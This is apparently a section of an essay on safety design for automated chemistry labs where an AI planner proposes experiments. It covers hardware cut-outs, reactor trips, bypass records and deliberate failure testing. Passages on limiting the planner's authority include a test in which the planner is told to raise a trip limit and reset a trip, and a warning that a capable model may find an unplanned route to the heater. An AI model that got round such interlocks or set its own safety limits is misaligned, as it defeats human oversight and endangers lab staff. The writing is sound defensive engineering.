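Software can reject mixtures already known to be dangerous. The simulation described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) does this before a run, using tables of chemical compatibility. This is useful, but a table of pairs can miss a reaction that needs three ingredients. A chemist could eventually review all 1,225 pairs of fifty reagents, but there are 19,600 groups of three. The check also works only if the bottles are labeled correctly.

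Keeping incompatible reagents off the same pump is the stronger protection, because the planner can combine only the reagents that a person has chosen to connect. Different fittings for acids and bleach would make a wrong connection harder, and a second person can compare the labels with the approved list.

This review matters most when the experiment changes. Georgia Tech's *Fume hood fire* describes an oil bath that overheated under aluminium foil, overflowed onto a hot plate and caught fire. The university traced the accident to the lack of a safety review before the researchers started an unfamiliar process. A planner can propose a new process every day, so the laboratory needs a rule for what counts as new. A new reagent, a larger quantity or a different heating bath should require a review, but a temperature change within the approved range should not.

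### When cutting the power is not safe

*OpenPodcar2* (2026), a self-driving research vehicle, has a handle that cuts power to the motor through a relay when the experimenter lets go. Its brake engages when the current stops, so loss of power leaves the vehicle in a safe state. A separate software stop can halt it more gently while the electronics still work. A reaction that gives off heat has no such brake and may continue without power.

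If the pump adds a reagent that reacts with the mixture and releases heat, and the laboratory fits a cooling coil, the safe response to overheating is to stop the heater and the feed but keep the stirrer and cooling running, with a backup supply for both. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* gives an example in which the safety function for such a reactor also closes the feed. Ji and colleagues stop FLARE's gas supply in two ways when the pressure gets too high, by closing one valve and cutting the power to another. The reactor's safety function could similarly cut off the pump and close a spring-loaded valve.

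A stirrer failure needs a different response. Reagent may have collected in a layer, and restarting the stirrer could make it react all at once. The safety layer should stop the feed and leave the decision about restarting to a chemist.

The reagent may also accumulate because the reaction hasn't started. A presentation on Emerson Exchange 365, a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, describes a trip that guards against this on an industrial reactor. A working reaction should make the reactor warmer than its cooling water. If the two temperatures stay within 10 degrees for more than 30 minutes while the feed pump is running, the trip stops the pump. This logic needs two temperatures, a timer and the state of the pump, so a safety PLC suits it better than relays.

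A physical limit on the reagent supply can reduce the hazard. Warming 300 g of toluene by 1 degree takes about 0.5 kilojoules, so heating it from 80 to 110 °C takes about 15 kilojoules. If the reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole, 0.15 moles of reagent could bring the toluene to 110 °C if it all reacted at once without cooling. A supply bottle that holds only 0.1 moles would leave a margin. This calculation fails if the heat starts a second reaction, such as a decomposition, so someone has to check for that first.

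### Limits that change between campaigns

A trip at 95 °C suits a run in toluene but is far too high for one in acetone. The laboratory therefore needs a fixed outer limit that protects the equipment and a lower limit for each campaign. A person sets the lower limit on the limiter with a key or tool.

The planner can suggest this lower limit but should not set it. Liu and colleagues report that in the Toronto laboratory, the agent drafts the limits for each measurement campaign and a researcher approves them. That is reasonable for the number of injections, since an error wastes only time and samples. For a temperature limit, a chemist should work out the number independently, because a plausible draft is easy to approve without checking.

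Approving each campaign once may also work better than approving each command. Ren and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for approval before it heats a reactor. But if it asks 40 times a day, people will probably start to approve without looking, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "proceed". A laboratory that approves whole campaigns still needs a quick way to amend an approved limit, which the Toronto team lacked when it raised its injection cap.

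### False trips

PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) notes that unnecessary trips are especially disruptive where shutting down and restarting take a long time. They also give people a reason to bypass the protection. The Emerson presentation reports frequent trips with some products, including one for which the cooling jacket stays warm for more than half an hour after the feed starts. It suggests making the temperature difference and the delay adjustable for each product. This is sensible if a person adjusts them through a controlled change, but letting the planner adjust them would undermine the protection.

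Even recommended equipment can cause this problem. Penn EHRS favours an IKA plate for unattended heating, but according to the NDSU list, IKA plates "can error out easily" and tend to overshoot. A plate that overshoots by 10 degrees needs a wider gap between its target and trip temperatures than one that doesn't.

The reactor's gap of 15 degrees should prevent most false trips. The control program can also reduce the heating at 88 °C, so that the cut-out acts only if this fails. If false trips continue, the laboratory could use three sensors and trip when any two read too high, as in Purdue's example of a distillation column. One faulty sensor then neither stops the experiment nor disables the protection. If each sensor has a 1% chance of being stuck at a low reading, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two are stuck is about 0.03%. This figure would not apply to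 three identical sensors coated with the same deposit, because their failures would not be independent.

### Resets, alarms and bypasses

Only a person standing at the reactor should be able to reset the cut-out, using a button that isn't connected to the computer. The reset should allow heating again without starting it, so the planner has to send a new command and the gate has to check it. Any trained user could reset a trip caused by low airflow once the hood works again. After an over-temperature trip, a second person should agree on the cause before anyone resets the cut-out, because a chemist who wants to finish the run has a reason to accept an easy explanation.

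The alarm for a trip should work even if the control computer has crashed. A spare contact on the contactor can switch on a lamp and siren in the laboratory, and a battery-powered dialler can call a phone over the mobile network. The call doesn't count as protection in the LOPA, since the reactor can overheat in six minutes, but it lets someone investigate before the evidence disappears. The control program should also log the trip and the temperatures and commands that preceded it.

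Sometimes a laboratory has to bypass an interlock, for instance to test a heater while the hood's airflow switch is broken. If there is no official way to do so, someone may bypass the switch with a piece of wire. A better option is a key switch with a timer that bypasses only the airflow switch and automatically restores the protection after 30 minutes. The over-temperature cut-out should have no bypass. For each use, the laboratory should record who turned the key, why, what replaced the protection and when the bypass ended. For the reactor, the replacement could be a person at the hood and a vessel filled with water instead of toluene.

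Du and colleagues recommend similar rules for the software locks that stop two programs from controlling one instrument. Each lock should record its owner and scope, and expire safely if the owner fails. Du and colleagues also log operators' overrides. A laboratory should review its bypass records every month, because repeated use of the same bypass suggests that the interlock has a fault or the wrong limit.

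### Testing by breaking things

Pressing a test button shows that the contactor opens, but not that the cut-out works when the control system has failed. The laboratory therefore has to cause control-system failures on purpose. Water is safe for most of these tests because the cut-out is set to trip at 95 °C and water boils at 100 °C, so a failed test produces only steam. Someone should stand by with a hand on the main switch.

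| Failure | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller | Stop the control program while the heater is at full power | The cut-out trips at 95 °C |
| Wrong control reading | Lift the control probe into the air | The cut-out trips at 95 °C |
| Shorted heater switch | Have an electrician connect the heater directly to the contactor | The cut-out trips at 95 °C |
| Broken safety sensor | Unplug the sensor | The heater loses power at once |
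| Lost network | Pull out the cable during heating and pumping | The pump and heater stop, and no old command runs after reconnection |
| Power cut | Switch the supply off and on | The heater stays off until someone resets it |
| Planner exceeds its authority | Tell the planner to raise the trip limit and reset a trip | Both attempts fail |

The network test checks the control program, so a failure there is less serious as long as the cut-out still works. The test of the planner's authority should use a capable model with access to everything the planner normally has, including any internet-connected sockets in the room, because the model may find a route to the heater that the designers forgot.

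Each test should also record how long the cut-out takes to act. Dearden suggests testing after 3, 6 and 12 months and lengthening the interval only as far as the required reliability allows. For this reactor, the LOPA calculation gives a maximum interval of about ten weeks. The laboratory should repeat the tests after any change to the wiring, the heating block or the control software. A software update can't affect a fixed cut-out unless somebody has connected the two, which the test can reveal.

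### When lighter measures are enough

A robot that pipettes harmless salt solutions at room temperature doesn't need most of these measures. If its worst failure is a spoiled sample, a command gate and a good log may be enough. If a control failure ruins €500 worth of samples once in ten years, the expected loss is €50 a year, which is less than the cost of testing a separate safety layer every few months.

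Purdue's targets for injuries follow a similar scale. The target for an injury that needs only first aid is once in 100 years. If a control failure that could cause such an injury happens every ten years, the laboratory needs a tenfold reduction in risk, which one simple independent protection can provide. If the same failure could cause a severe injury, the laboratory needs a 1,000-fold reduction.

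The level of protection has to match the experiment as well as the instrument. The same heating plate can hold salt water one day and toluene the next. If the laboratory has approved the plate only for water, the toluene should stay in a locked cabinet that the robot can't open, so that the planner has no way of getting it onto the plate.
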